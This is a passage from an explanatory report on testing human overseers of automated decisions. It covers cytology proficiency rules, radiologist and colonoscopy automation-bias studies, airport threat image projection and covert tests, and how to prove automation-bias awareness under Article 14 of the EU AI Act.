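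If her accuracy stays the same, the better reader has only about one chance in 1,800 of failing all three tests and having to stop work. But the retests also help the weaker reader, who has a 69% chance of passing one of the three without improving at all.

Using 20 slides from the start, with a pass mark of 18, would cut the weaker reader's chance of passing the first test from 38% to 21%, and the better reader would fail slightly less often. Every reader would spend up to two more hours a year on testing, and the tests would require many more slides with confirmed answers. The testing procedure was last amended in December 1994.

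The scoring penalizes some mistakes more than others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, a correct answer on the ten-slide test earns 10 points, while calling a high-grade slide normal loses 5. A reader who does that once and gets everything else right scores 85 and fails. Calling a low-grade slide normal scores zero, so a reader whose only mistake is one such slide passes with 90. One high-grade slide called normal is also enough to fail the 20-slide test.

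This weighting reflects the harm to the patient, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few slides. If a set contains three high-grade slides, a reader who calls one in 20 such slides normal has a 14% chance of failing for that reason alone.

Cytotechnologists receive 5 points for calling a normal slide abnormal, and pathologists receive none. The difference makes sense because a pathologist will check the cytotechnologist's abnormal findings, whereas the pathologist's mistake goes into the patient's report. A cytotechnologist who called every slide abnormal would still fail, with a score of 75 on a set with five abnormal slides.

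### Limits on the daily workload

CLIA also limits how fast people work, which few of the rules for overseers of AI systems do. The eCFR gives a maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which is an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a target. A supervisor must set a limit for each person who screens slides, based on that person's accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months.

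To judge cytotechnologists' accuracy, the laboratory has a second qualified person review at least 10% of the cases they consider normal before it reports the results. The sample includes both random cases and cases from women at higher risk. Suppose a cytotechnologist passes 15,000 cases a year as normal and 60 of them are abnormal. A random 10% would contain about six of the 60, and a reviewer who recognised 80% of abnormal cases would find about five. That is enough to raise doubts about the cytotechnologist's work, though most of the 60 women would still get the wrong result.

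Whenever a patient turns out to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any smears reported as normal that it still holds for her from the previous five years. This can reveal an omission error long after it happened, whereas a bank has no similar way to find the good applicants it refused.

Cytotechnologists have objected to the workload limit. In a comment to the federal advisory committee on laboratories, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the limit predated automated screening, and asked for more accurate records of the hours people spend looking at slides, as opposed to entering data or resting. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) set out the issue for the committee, which was then discussing how to count work done with machines that help to screen slides. The limit of 100 remains, but laboratories count machine-assisted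 slides differently.

These machines scan a slide and direct the reader to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If she sees nothing suspicious there, the slide counts as half a slide, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. If she sees something suspicious, she has to examine the whole slide by hand, which adds a full slide to her count.

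A reader who examines one slide in ten by hand could therefore get through about 166 a day, at just under three minutes each. The machine saves time because she no longer looks at every part of every slide, so she depends on it to find the right areas. If it misses the abnormal cells, she may not see them, however skilled she is.

New York State has responded by requiring laboratories to assess these readers at least every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with such a machine (Wadsworth Center, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026).

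### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen

In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups' scores differed by less than three percentage points, which matters just as much to anyone designing a test.

The three groups would have scored almost equally on a test that supplied only correct suggestions. Such a test would not have shown that the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, or that even they answered incorrectly more than half the time when they received one. A test without any suggestions would measure how well someone reads a mammogram, but not whether they keep to their own reading when a computer's suggestion differs from it.

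The AI product was fictitious, so the result did not depend on the quality of the AI available in 2023. It shows that professional readers can give up a correct judgement to follow a machine they have only just come to trust, as physicians in the later Lahore trial probably did with a chatbot.

### Finding polyps after the AI is switched off

A reader may also become worse at working alone. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

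*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

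| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work alone. The changes in the number of adenomas and in cancers found were small enough that they could be due to chance.

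Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons not to conclude that AI caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and adjustment may not have removed every relevant difference. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had an examination without AI in the second period. With only 19 doctors, there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. Their detection rate was low throughout, at 25.7% overall compared with a US target of 35%, so the results may not apply to doctors with higher rates.

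The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera. If they spent less time after the AI was introduced, that alone could explain the lower rate. The AI might still be the underlying cause, because doctors who are used to a machine's help may begin to hurry. But the remedy would then be a minimum examination time, whereas doctors who had lost the ability to recognise growths would need practice.

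The most serious weakness is that all four centres introduced AI, so the researchers had no similar centres without it to show whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway. Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a perceptual skill, so a change in attention or effort seems more likely. Scientific American reports that the researchers similarly think doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. One of them, Yuichi Mori, says that more studies must confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

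Even if the effect is real, it is not enough reason for hospitals to give up the software. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If a hospital examined 1,000 patients and had the AI available for 950 of them, the AI would help doctors find adenomas in about 77 more patients. In the other 50, a loss of 6 percentage points would mean finding adenomas in three fewer patients. (The trials may overstate the benefit if using AI had already made the doctors in them worse at unassisted examinations.) The loss matters more for oversight than for these totals, because a doctor who searches less carefully is also less likely to find what the AI fails to mark.

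### Do the regimes test readers with AI?

None of the three sets of rules requires testing readers with and without AI, or with faulty AI advice. The US mammography rules have no reading test. They require eight hours of training before a physician reads images from a new "mammographic modality", but this means a new way of producing the image, such as digital instead of film, so software that helps to read the image probably does not count. The CLIA test uses glass slides, and the test rule does not mention screening machines, although laboratories that use one must follow the manufacturer's instructions. The UK guidance, last updated in September 2024, tells readers to develop skills for new technology, but its examples are biopsies and magnetic resonance imaging, not AI.

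The volume rules also do not distinguish readings made alone from those made with AI. A radiologist could read 5,000 mammograms a year, see the software's marks on every one, and meet the UK minimum without practising the unaided judgement that the minimum was meant to preserve. The Polish doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout the study, so a minimum volume would not have revealed their lower detection rate.

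CLIA contains a precedent for testing people with the help they normally receive. A pathologist who routinely reads slides only after a cytotechnologist has examined them may take the test on slides already screened by a cytotechnologist from the same laboratory. This is realistic, but a weak pathologist can pass by relying on a good cytotechnologist. The test would reveal the pathologist's own ability only if the cytotechnologist made a mistake, and the rule does not require mistakes to be introduced deliberately.

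PERFORMS would be the easiest of the three to adapt, because it already has confirmed cases, hundreds of readers and a way to give each of them feedback. Readers could take one set alone and a comparable set with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The second set would need to include both cancers the software missed and healthy women it flagged, since people who resist one kind of error may still make the other. A reader who did well alone but followed the wrong suggestions would need practice on cases where the software fails, rather than a higher reading volume, and perhaps a screen that hides the software's suggestion until she has recorded her own assessment.

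## Airport security screeners: false threats inserted into live work

An airport screener has a few seconds to decide whether the X-ray image of a bag might show a gun, a knife or a bomb. Real bombs are so rare that she may never see one, so her employer cannot judge her by how many she finds. Mammogram readers, who have a milder version of this problem, take test sets outside their ordinary work. Many airports instead test screeners during live work, using software that adds fake weapons to the images of real passengers' bags.

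### How threat image projection works

The technique is called threat image projection (TIP). Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the usual version. The software takes an X-ray image of a threat from a library, chooses a position and angle for it in the image of a bag, and merges the two so that the colours and edges match. The screener gets no warning. After she responds, a message tells her that the threat was fictitious if she marked the bag as suspicious, or that she missed one if she let the bag through. The system logs each response. Her "hit rate" is the share of fictitious threats she catches, which makes it a detection rate for seeded errors.

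Some systems show the screener an entire fictitious bag instead. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows this only where she cannot see the bags entering the machine, since she would otherwise notice that the bag on the screen was not among them. The image library must also be large enough that she is unlikely to see the same fictitious bag twice in 12 months.

Both versions require a personal login, and the system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. The screener also gets a message if she reports a threat when the software has not inserted one. Someone must then search the bag, because the object may be real.

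### What the law requires of screeners

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees airport screening. Both EU and US rules combine training, individual evaluation and tests at the checkpoint.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening alone | Training, then theory, practical and image interpretation tests | 40 hours in class, 60 hours on the job and certification tests |
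| Recurrent training | 6 hours of image training and testing every 6 months, or TIP at work | Annual training |
| Individual evaluation | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Recertification | At least every 3 years | Part of the annual evaluation |
| Covert tests at the checkpoint | Required at larger airports, at intervals each country sets | Required, with no interval in the statute |

Threat image projection (TIP) can replace the six hours of EU training only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of her working hours on a machine that uses TIP. The published rules do not specify how many false threats she must see, only that the airport must be able to adjust the percentage.

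They do not give a minimum hit rate either. According to the regulation's recitals, the European Commission put some of the detailed measures into a separate, unpublished decision. Attackers could learn from a published pass mark how often screeners may fail, which is a good reason for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the standard is strict.

Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports, a screener who scores below the minimum must take remedial training and pass an image interpretation test before returning to the X-ray machine. The European Commission also requires airports to give each screener her six-monthly evaluation results and to use them to plan her training.

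*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened EU certification from 1 January 2026. To be recertified, a screener who operates an X-ray machine must complete a theory test or interview, a standardised image test, and either a practical test or an evaluation of her performance at work. Her employer may carry out the evaluation at work, but the national authority, or someone acting on its behalf, must run the theory and image tests. If she does not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months, she loses her authorisation.

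US law also bars a screener who fails an operational test from performing the function tested until she has successfully completed remedial training (*49 U.S.C. § 44935*). The statute itself does not require a retest, though the training may include one. A screener also needs a satisfactory annual evaluation to keep her job.

### Why rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

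Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in how people respond. Screeners can still tell weapons from harmless items, but they need stronger evidence before they stop a bag. In the standard model of such decisions, a screener who catches 93% of weapons and wrongly stops 15% of harmless bags is no better at telling the two apart than one who catches 70% and wrongly stops 2.4%. Long runs of harmless bags push screeners towards the lower pair of figures.

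Threat image projection (TIP) is meant to help screeners miss fewer threats by making targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues provide some support for this in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Several of the remedies they tried failed, but a short burst of images with many targets and full feedback helped. Afterward, people maintained a better balance between misses and false alarms, even though targets were rare again and feedback had stopped. TIP also gives feedback, but it spreads its targets through the shift, so targets would still be rare if the software added a threat to one bag in 50.

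This makes it plausible that TIP improves detection, but it is not a test of TIP at an airport. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that frequent feedback may keep screeners motivated, though their study measured how realistic the images were, not whether screeners found more weapons. The evidence for practice away from the checkpoint is more direct. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that several studies have shown that screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection. To test TIP itself, an airport could switch it off for randomly chosen screeners and then send real test objects through everyone's lanes, though an airport that believed in TIP would understandably hesitate to do this.

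### Can screeners recognise the fakes?

A screener's hit rate on false threats predicts how well they find real weapons only if the false threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues took 600 TIP images from a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the false threats, and had 51 of the airport's screeners rate them. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible faults, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe or floated at an odd angle. They considered 26% unrealistic as scenarios, for instance because no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, with a rate of 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

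If screeners caught all the flawed images, they would have caught only about 82% of the rest, since 34% + (66% × 0.82) is roughly 88%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the raters had just spent an hour learning what the faults look like, and they judged only 14% of the images artificial when asked for a general impression. A busy screener with a few seconds for each image would presumably notice less. An airport could reduce the problem by projecting fewer threats, but it would then learn less about how well screeners check trays.

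*Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports had not submitted complete TIP results in any fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA had also not looked for national trends in the results it did receive.

The TSA improved its data collection after the audit and analysed several months of results. It concluded in 2017 that TIP keeps screeners vigilant but cannot usefully guide training, because the software inserts threats at random. This reason is weak, because random insertion is a good way to find out whether screeners miss one kind of explosive more often than others. EU rules allow airports to base recurrent training on the TIP images that screeners miss most often, combined with images of recently captured threats.

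### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a prohibited object through the checkpoint. The best-known results appeared in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 tests. Its sources were officials briefed on the findings of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. According to WTVR (2015), government officials confirmed the figures to CNN.

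The inspector general has never officially published the figures. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), omits even the number of tests. If the reported figures are right, screeners stopped 4% of the objects, and a true detection rate above about 12% would be unlikely to produce a result that low.

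In his official account to Congress, *Statement of John Roth* (2015), Roth, then the inspector general, called the test results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports tested. He attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. He said the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training, although ABC News had described them as "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system. Their lack of special training makes the results look worse, because a real attacker might prepare more carefully.

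The department responded by ordering training for all screeners, revising procedures and retesting equipment. Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that by June 2016 the TSA had a list of 22 major corrective actions, 21 of which were still open. Roth was nevertheless satisfied with how the TSA was responding.

Later tests also found problems, but the official summaries give no failure rates, so the public cannot tell whether detection has improved. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in screeners' performance and in their equipment. The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and in 2015 it set up a process to fix the vulnerabilities they revealed. Inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities to this process, and none had been formally resolved by September 2018, according to a GAO finding quoted in Defense Daily.

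The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026) also requires EU countries to run covert tests for passengers and cabin baggage at every airport with more than two million passengers a year. The auditors must have no financial ties to the airport they test, so they are more independent than the check pilots whom US airlines employ. But each national authority decides how often to test and may use announced tests where covert ones are impractical.

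### Why the two measures disagree

The 88% hit rate and the 4% covert detection rate come from different places and measure different tasks. The 88% describes how screeners at one European airport read X-ray images, while the American tests in 2015 focused on body scanners and on how staff dealt with the alarms. Projected images cannot test pat-downs. In one of the American tests, according to ABC News, a detector sounded an alarm, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

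Even for bags, TIP tests only the first step, spotting a weapon on the screen. If a screener spots 88% of weapons but the colleague who searches the bags finds only half of those, the checkpoint stops 44%, while the screener's TIP score is still 88%.

Results also depend on the choice of threats. TIP draws its images from a library, so its results depend on how hard those images are to detect. A covert tester can choose an object and a hiding place that exploit a known weakness. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told Congress that the agency's testers were like "super terrorists" who knew the protocols exactly. The TSA has also said that its covert testing "is not a test of how good our officers are", because the aim is to find holes in the system. That argument is somewhat persuasive for tests by the TSA's own specialists, but much less so for tests by Roth's untrained auditors.

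Covert tests can also overstate how well screeners perform. In 2015, the TSA found that one of its own covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably higher than screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

An airport therefore needs both measures. TIP can produce hundreds of results for each screener, enough to identify someone who needs help, while a screener may go years without encountering a covert test. But only a test with a real object can show whether the whole checkpoint works. If TIP hit rates are high but covert testers still get through, more image training is unlikely to solve the problem.

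### When software looks for the weapons

Machines have flagged possible explosives for years, and newer software also looks for guns, knives and other prohibited items. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, tests these systems against a common standard. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that its software had passed, after Dutch approval in April 2025. Smiths Detection (2026) announced a pass in April. Both manufacturers call the result ECAC certification, but ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, which remain up to each country's authority. ECAC (2026) last updated its list of evaluated systems on 28 July.

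Smiths Detection says its result makes possible "alarm-only screening", in which a screener looks only at the images that the software flags. Suppose 20 bags in 10,000 contain a knife, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless bags. The screener then sees 517 images instead of 10,000, and 18 of them show a knife. That raises the share of images with a knife from 0.2% to 3.5%, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

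The other two knives pass through without anyone looking at the bags. If the screener also checked the 9,483 unflagged bags and spotted half of the knives in them, she would find one more knife, and the check would take about 26 hours at ten seconds a bag. An airport might reasonably decide that her time is better spent elsewhere, but her employer should not then describe her as a safeguard against threats the software misses.

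TIP would have to change too. If the software adds a false gun after the detection algorithm has run, the gun triggers no alarm and, in alarm-only screening, no one sees it. If the software adds the gun beforehand, the alarm may reveal it to the screener. An airport that still has people view every bag would need some false threats without an alarm, and some alarms on harmless objects, to find out whether a screener relies too much on the alarms.

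EU training rules already cover part of this new role. Screeners must learn the capabilities and limitations of their equipment and how human behaviour can affect security. The listed competences do not mention automation bias by name.

### Could a bank or benefits office do the same?

Inserting false cases works for luggage because a screener who misses a gun has clearly made an error. Many loan and benefit decisions have no clear right answer. If two experienced officers would disagree about whether a self-employed applicant can afford a loan, the bank cannot count either view as an error. Banks and benefit agencies could still insert errors that are clear under any reading of the rules, such as a repaid debt counted as outstanding or a disability payment calculated from the wrong date of birth. This would show whether officers check the file, but not whether they judge difficult cases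 well.

Realistic fakes are easier to make in one respect, because the office can leave a genuine file untouched and change only the system's recommendation. However, the false recommendation has to resemble the mistakes the system really makes. If the planted errors are all absurd refusals, officers will learn to spot only those. The office also needs files in which the system has failed to flag a problem, such as a forged payslip, or it will test only for commission errors.

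An entirely fictitious applicant, like a fictitious bag, works as a test only if the person being tested cannot check whether it is real. An officer who telephones claimants or looks them up in another database will soon discover that the applicant does not exist. The most careful officers would discover this most often, which would spoil the test for them.

The software can easily tell the officer that she has accepted a planted error as soon as she clicks "approve", while she still remembers why. This gives her the prompt feedback that loan decisions normally lack. But planted errors also change how often the system appears to be wrong, and an officer who expects them may start to overrule sound recommendations. Excessive suspicion at an airport delays a passenger for a few minutes during a bag search, whereas in a benefits office it may lead an officer to refuse money to someone who was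 entitled to it. The office would therefore have to count wrongly rejected recommendations as well as missed errors.

Protecting the person whose case is used is the hardest condition to meet. At an airport, a false threat image delays the passenger by a few seconds at most, and she never learns of it. If a benefits office plants a false refusal in a live claim and the officer accepts it, the software must stop the decision before it reaches the claimant or any other system. If this fails, a staff test could leave someone without rent money. Even if the safeguard works, the officer has seen a false reason to refuse the claimant, which may influence her when she decides the case properly. The office should therefore give the live claim to a colleague.

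Using closed cases avoids most of this risk. The office can take old claims whose outcome is certain, change the personal details and mix them into the queue, so the officer's decision affects nobody. However, the office has to replace these cases when the benefit rules change, and staff may recognise a claim they handled themselves.

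## Proving awareness of automation bias to a regulator or court

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is harder to measure than error detection, which an office can test by planting errors among closed cases and counting how many its officers catch. From December 2027, authorities will be able to fine a provider that does not meet this requirement, but they will first have to prove the failure.

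Suppose a bank employee reviews an AI system's recommendations on 40 loan applications a day, or 8,800 a year. The system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, so she gets about nine wrong recommendations a year. In one, the system counts a debt that the applicant has repaid. She follows the recommendation and refuses the loan, and the applicant complains. The authority suspects that the software's design encouraged her to agree without checking.

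### Why a wrong decision does not prove bias

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is an inner state. Courts can establish inner states, such as criminal intent, under ordinary rules of evidence, usually by inferring them from conduct. But a reviewer's conduct is weak evidence of her awareness, because she may know about automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. Skitka's best-instructed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

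A single decision is also weak evidence of what caused it. The reviewer may have misread the letter confirming repayment, or considered the debt and decided that it did not matter. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points, whereas a legal case may concern only one decision. Complaints also expose a reviewer's mistakes but not her successes. A reviewer who sees nine wrong recommendations a year and catches 90% of them has about a 60% chance of missing at least one each year, so even a good reviewer will eventually give someone grounds for complaint.

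In other cases, people disagree about the right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, which fails the provider's 80% rule. If the recruiter lets the result stand, the authority might say she deferred to the machine. She might reply that she examined the candidates and found the selection fair.

Selection figures for ten women and ten men would not settle whether the system's output was correct, even if everyone accepted the 80% rule. If every candidate had the same 35% chance of selection, luck alone would put the women's selection rate below 80% of the men's in about 36% of such groups. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, luck would be an implausible explanation for selection rates of 30% for women and 40% for men, but the parties could still argue about whether the men were better qualified. Until they agree on the correct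 outcome, nobody can say whether the recruiter was wrong to accept the system's output.

This obstacle is much smaller in the case of the repaid debt, because the letter is in the file. It is greatest when AI assists a court, which is also a high-risk use. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

### Would a warning be enough?

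Proving awareness would be much easier if Article 14 required only a notice, because an authority could then check the manual for one. The wording offers some support for this reading, since providers must "enable" awareness "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers also do not control what a bank's employee has in mind when using the system.

The structure of the article supports Laux and Ruschemeier's objection that oversight must be effective. The clause on automation bias is in the fourth paragraph, which is expressly meant to implement the first three, and the first requires systems that people can oversee effectively. Recital 73, in the copy published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also calls for mechanisms to "guide and inform"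 them about whether, when and how to intervene, which a paragraph in a manual hardly does.

A further argument is that when lawmakers softened the duty on AI literacy in the 2026 amendment, they added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy, but added no such sentence to Article 14.

The effectiveness reading is therefore the better one, but it leaves open how effective oversight must be. The Act sets no detection rate, and a court would hesitate to invent one before upholding a fine of several million euros. Laux and Ruschemeier are themselves unsure whether lawmakers thought awareness alone would be an adequate remedy.

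A court could avoid choosing a number by asking whether the provider had checked that its measures worked. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that without such an assessment, the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless. Under this test, a provider that had never watched anyone use its system could lose, whatever the applicant's reviewer was thinking. The question would also be easier to answer because it concerns how a sample of suitable users performs with the system rather than one person's state of mind.

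### What an expert could establish

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. An authority could in theory re-enact the bank's process as an experiment, but they expect this to cost too much and take too long. There is also no established test of an individual's susceptibility. The Implicit Association Test, a well-known psychological test for unconscious social bias, would not measure automation bias, which mainly concerns attention. Psychologists also still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour.

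An expert could instead examine the conditions in which the reviewer worked. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest checking what information she received about automation bias and whether the time stamps of her decisions show signs of poor attention. The provider's technical documentation, the instructions for use and the system's logs would supply much of the evidence. An expert might find that the screen displayed the recommendation in large red letters, while the applicant's correspondence took three clicks to open.

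This approach works better for showing that an arrangement is risky than for showing that it caused a particular refusal. The company's expert could also cite research with contrary results, since findings on the effect of time pressure, for example, are mixed.

The court would then have to choose between experts. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Court of Justice of the European Union is reluctant to establish facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In past cases involving uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. However, most disputes about the AI Act would begin before a national authority or court, where the rules of evidence differ by country.

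Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that a regulator can verify an overseer's ability to override the system no better than a customer can. Both can see that someone was assigned and trained, but these facts are a poor proxy for that ability. In a study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer's argument holds for a regulator who only reads documents. A regulator who can have overseers tested on cases with known errors is in a better position, because such tests can measure the ability to override, as the knee study did.

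### Checklists or experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss the choice between documents and tests. They expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes: an auditor working through a checklist and researchers measuring whether people oversee the system effectively.

Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items: whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust the system too much, whether her training was adequate, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could check these in an afternoon, and a small company could prepare for them without hiring a psychologist. But a leaflet would satisfy the first item, and the second leaves open what counts as adequate training. More specific items, such as a maximum session length, would help, but Langer and colleagues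 see no natural point at which to stop adding them.

In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad recommendations. A provider could also test two versions of its screen against each other. Such tests produce direct evidence, but they require people who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. If the provider updated its system every month and the bank retested its reviewer each time on 60 files at 12 minutes each, she would spend 144 hours a year on tests, about 8% of her working time.

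Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an experiment, which would be run when the checklist gives no clear answer. But nearly everyone passes a vague checklist, so the experiment would usually not be run. They themselves warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that after an incident a company could justify whatever it had done as the best available option.

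A more useful combination might follow the Act's division of duties. The provider would test its system on suitable users before selling it and publish the test conditions. The bank would then use its checklist to compare its own conditions with those. If the test users had 12 minutes for each file and the bank allows three, an auditor could see without running an experiment that the provider's result does not apply to the bank.

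Official checklists are beginning to cover results as well as procedures. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in its TechDispatch briefing *Human oversight* (2025) against assuming that automation does not influence human judgement. The supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers users' training and competence, as well as logs, performance indicators and root-cause analysis after a failure, according to the law firm DLA Piper. An institution could still choose an indicator that makes it look good, such as the number of cases reviewed.

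### Spain's "forced error mode"

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further and recommends that providers build a test for automation bias into the system. This "forced error mode" makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The recommendation appears in AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14, which came out of a Spanish pilot project where companies and authorities worked together on the Act's requirements.

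The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and as a training exercise, then analyses how people responded. In one of the guide's examples, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system proposes an amount of public aid that does not fit a family's income and needs.

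The error-planting mode works only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. The environment should contain data and cases like those in production. Running the exercise outside live use makes it a kind of proficiency check, so it may overstate how well people perform on an ordinary day.

AESIA does not set a number of errors or a pass mark. Both of its examples test for commission errors, so a bank that copied them would not test for omission errors. The guide's list of technical documents includes manuals that describe the forced error mode, but it does not include the results of using that mode. An authority that followed the list could therefore confirm that the bank had a test available, but not how its staff had performed.

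### The draft European standard

A European standard may eventually make testing a normal part of compliance. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared by then, on quality management.

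The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, goes further than the Act, which mentions only awareness of automation bias. The draft has one clause on awareness and another on testing for the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require a test of every oversight arrangement. They proposed that standards at least refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist verified by psychologists.

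Only the draft's contents list is freely available. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows both clauses and the next topic starting on page 21, so the two clauses together fill less than a page. That leaves little room for a detailed test procedure, though the clauses could refer to one elsewhere. The headings don't show whether a provider must test real users, how many errors a test should contain, or whether there is a pass mark. DIN sells the full text from 105.20 euros.

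DIN invited comments until 7 October 2026, and the standards bodies do not appear to have announced the outcome of the enquiry. If the vote was favourable, the next version could be the final one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to allow publication directly after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this work. Openness matters here because the clause may determine what counts as proof, and the people whose loans or jobs depend on it cannot easily read it.

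The standard will probably cover the bank's software more than the bank's reviewer. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British comment page for the draft, the standard is intended mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. It may still affect the reviewer indirectly, because the German engineering association VDE expects it to cover the competence requirements that a provider states in its instructions for use, and the Act obliges deployers to follow those instructions.

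### How many errors a test needs

Any test of detection has to include enough errors. To measure its reviewer's performance on real cases, the bank would have to find the errors she missed, which means having someone else examine all 8,800 files. At 12 minutes each, this would occupy a second full-time reviewer for the whole year.

If the bank did this and she caught six of the nine errors, her measured detection rate would be 67%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 88%. Planting 100 errors would give a much more precise estimate.

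| Evidence | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of real errors | 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% |
| One year of real errors | 6 of 9 | 35% to 88% |
| 100 seeded errors | 67 of 100 | 57% to 75% |

With so few real errors, the result of a case may depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the law required a detection rate of 80%, a reviewer who exactly met that standard would still catch six or fewer of nine errors about one year in four, so the authority could not convincingly prove a breach from a score of six. The bank could not prove compliance from that score either, since a reviewer who caught only half of all errors would catch six or more about one year in four.

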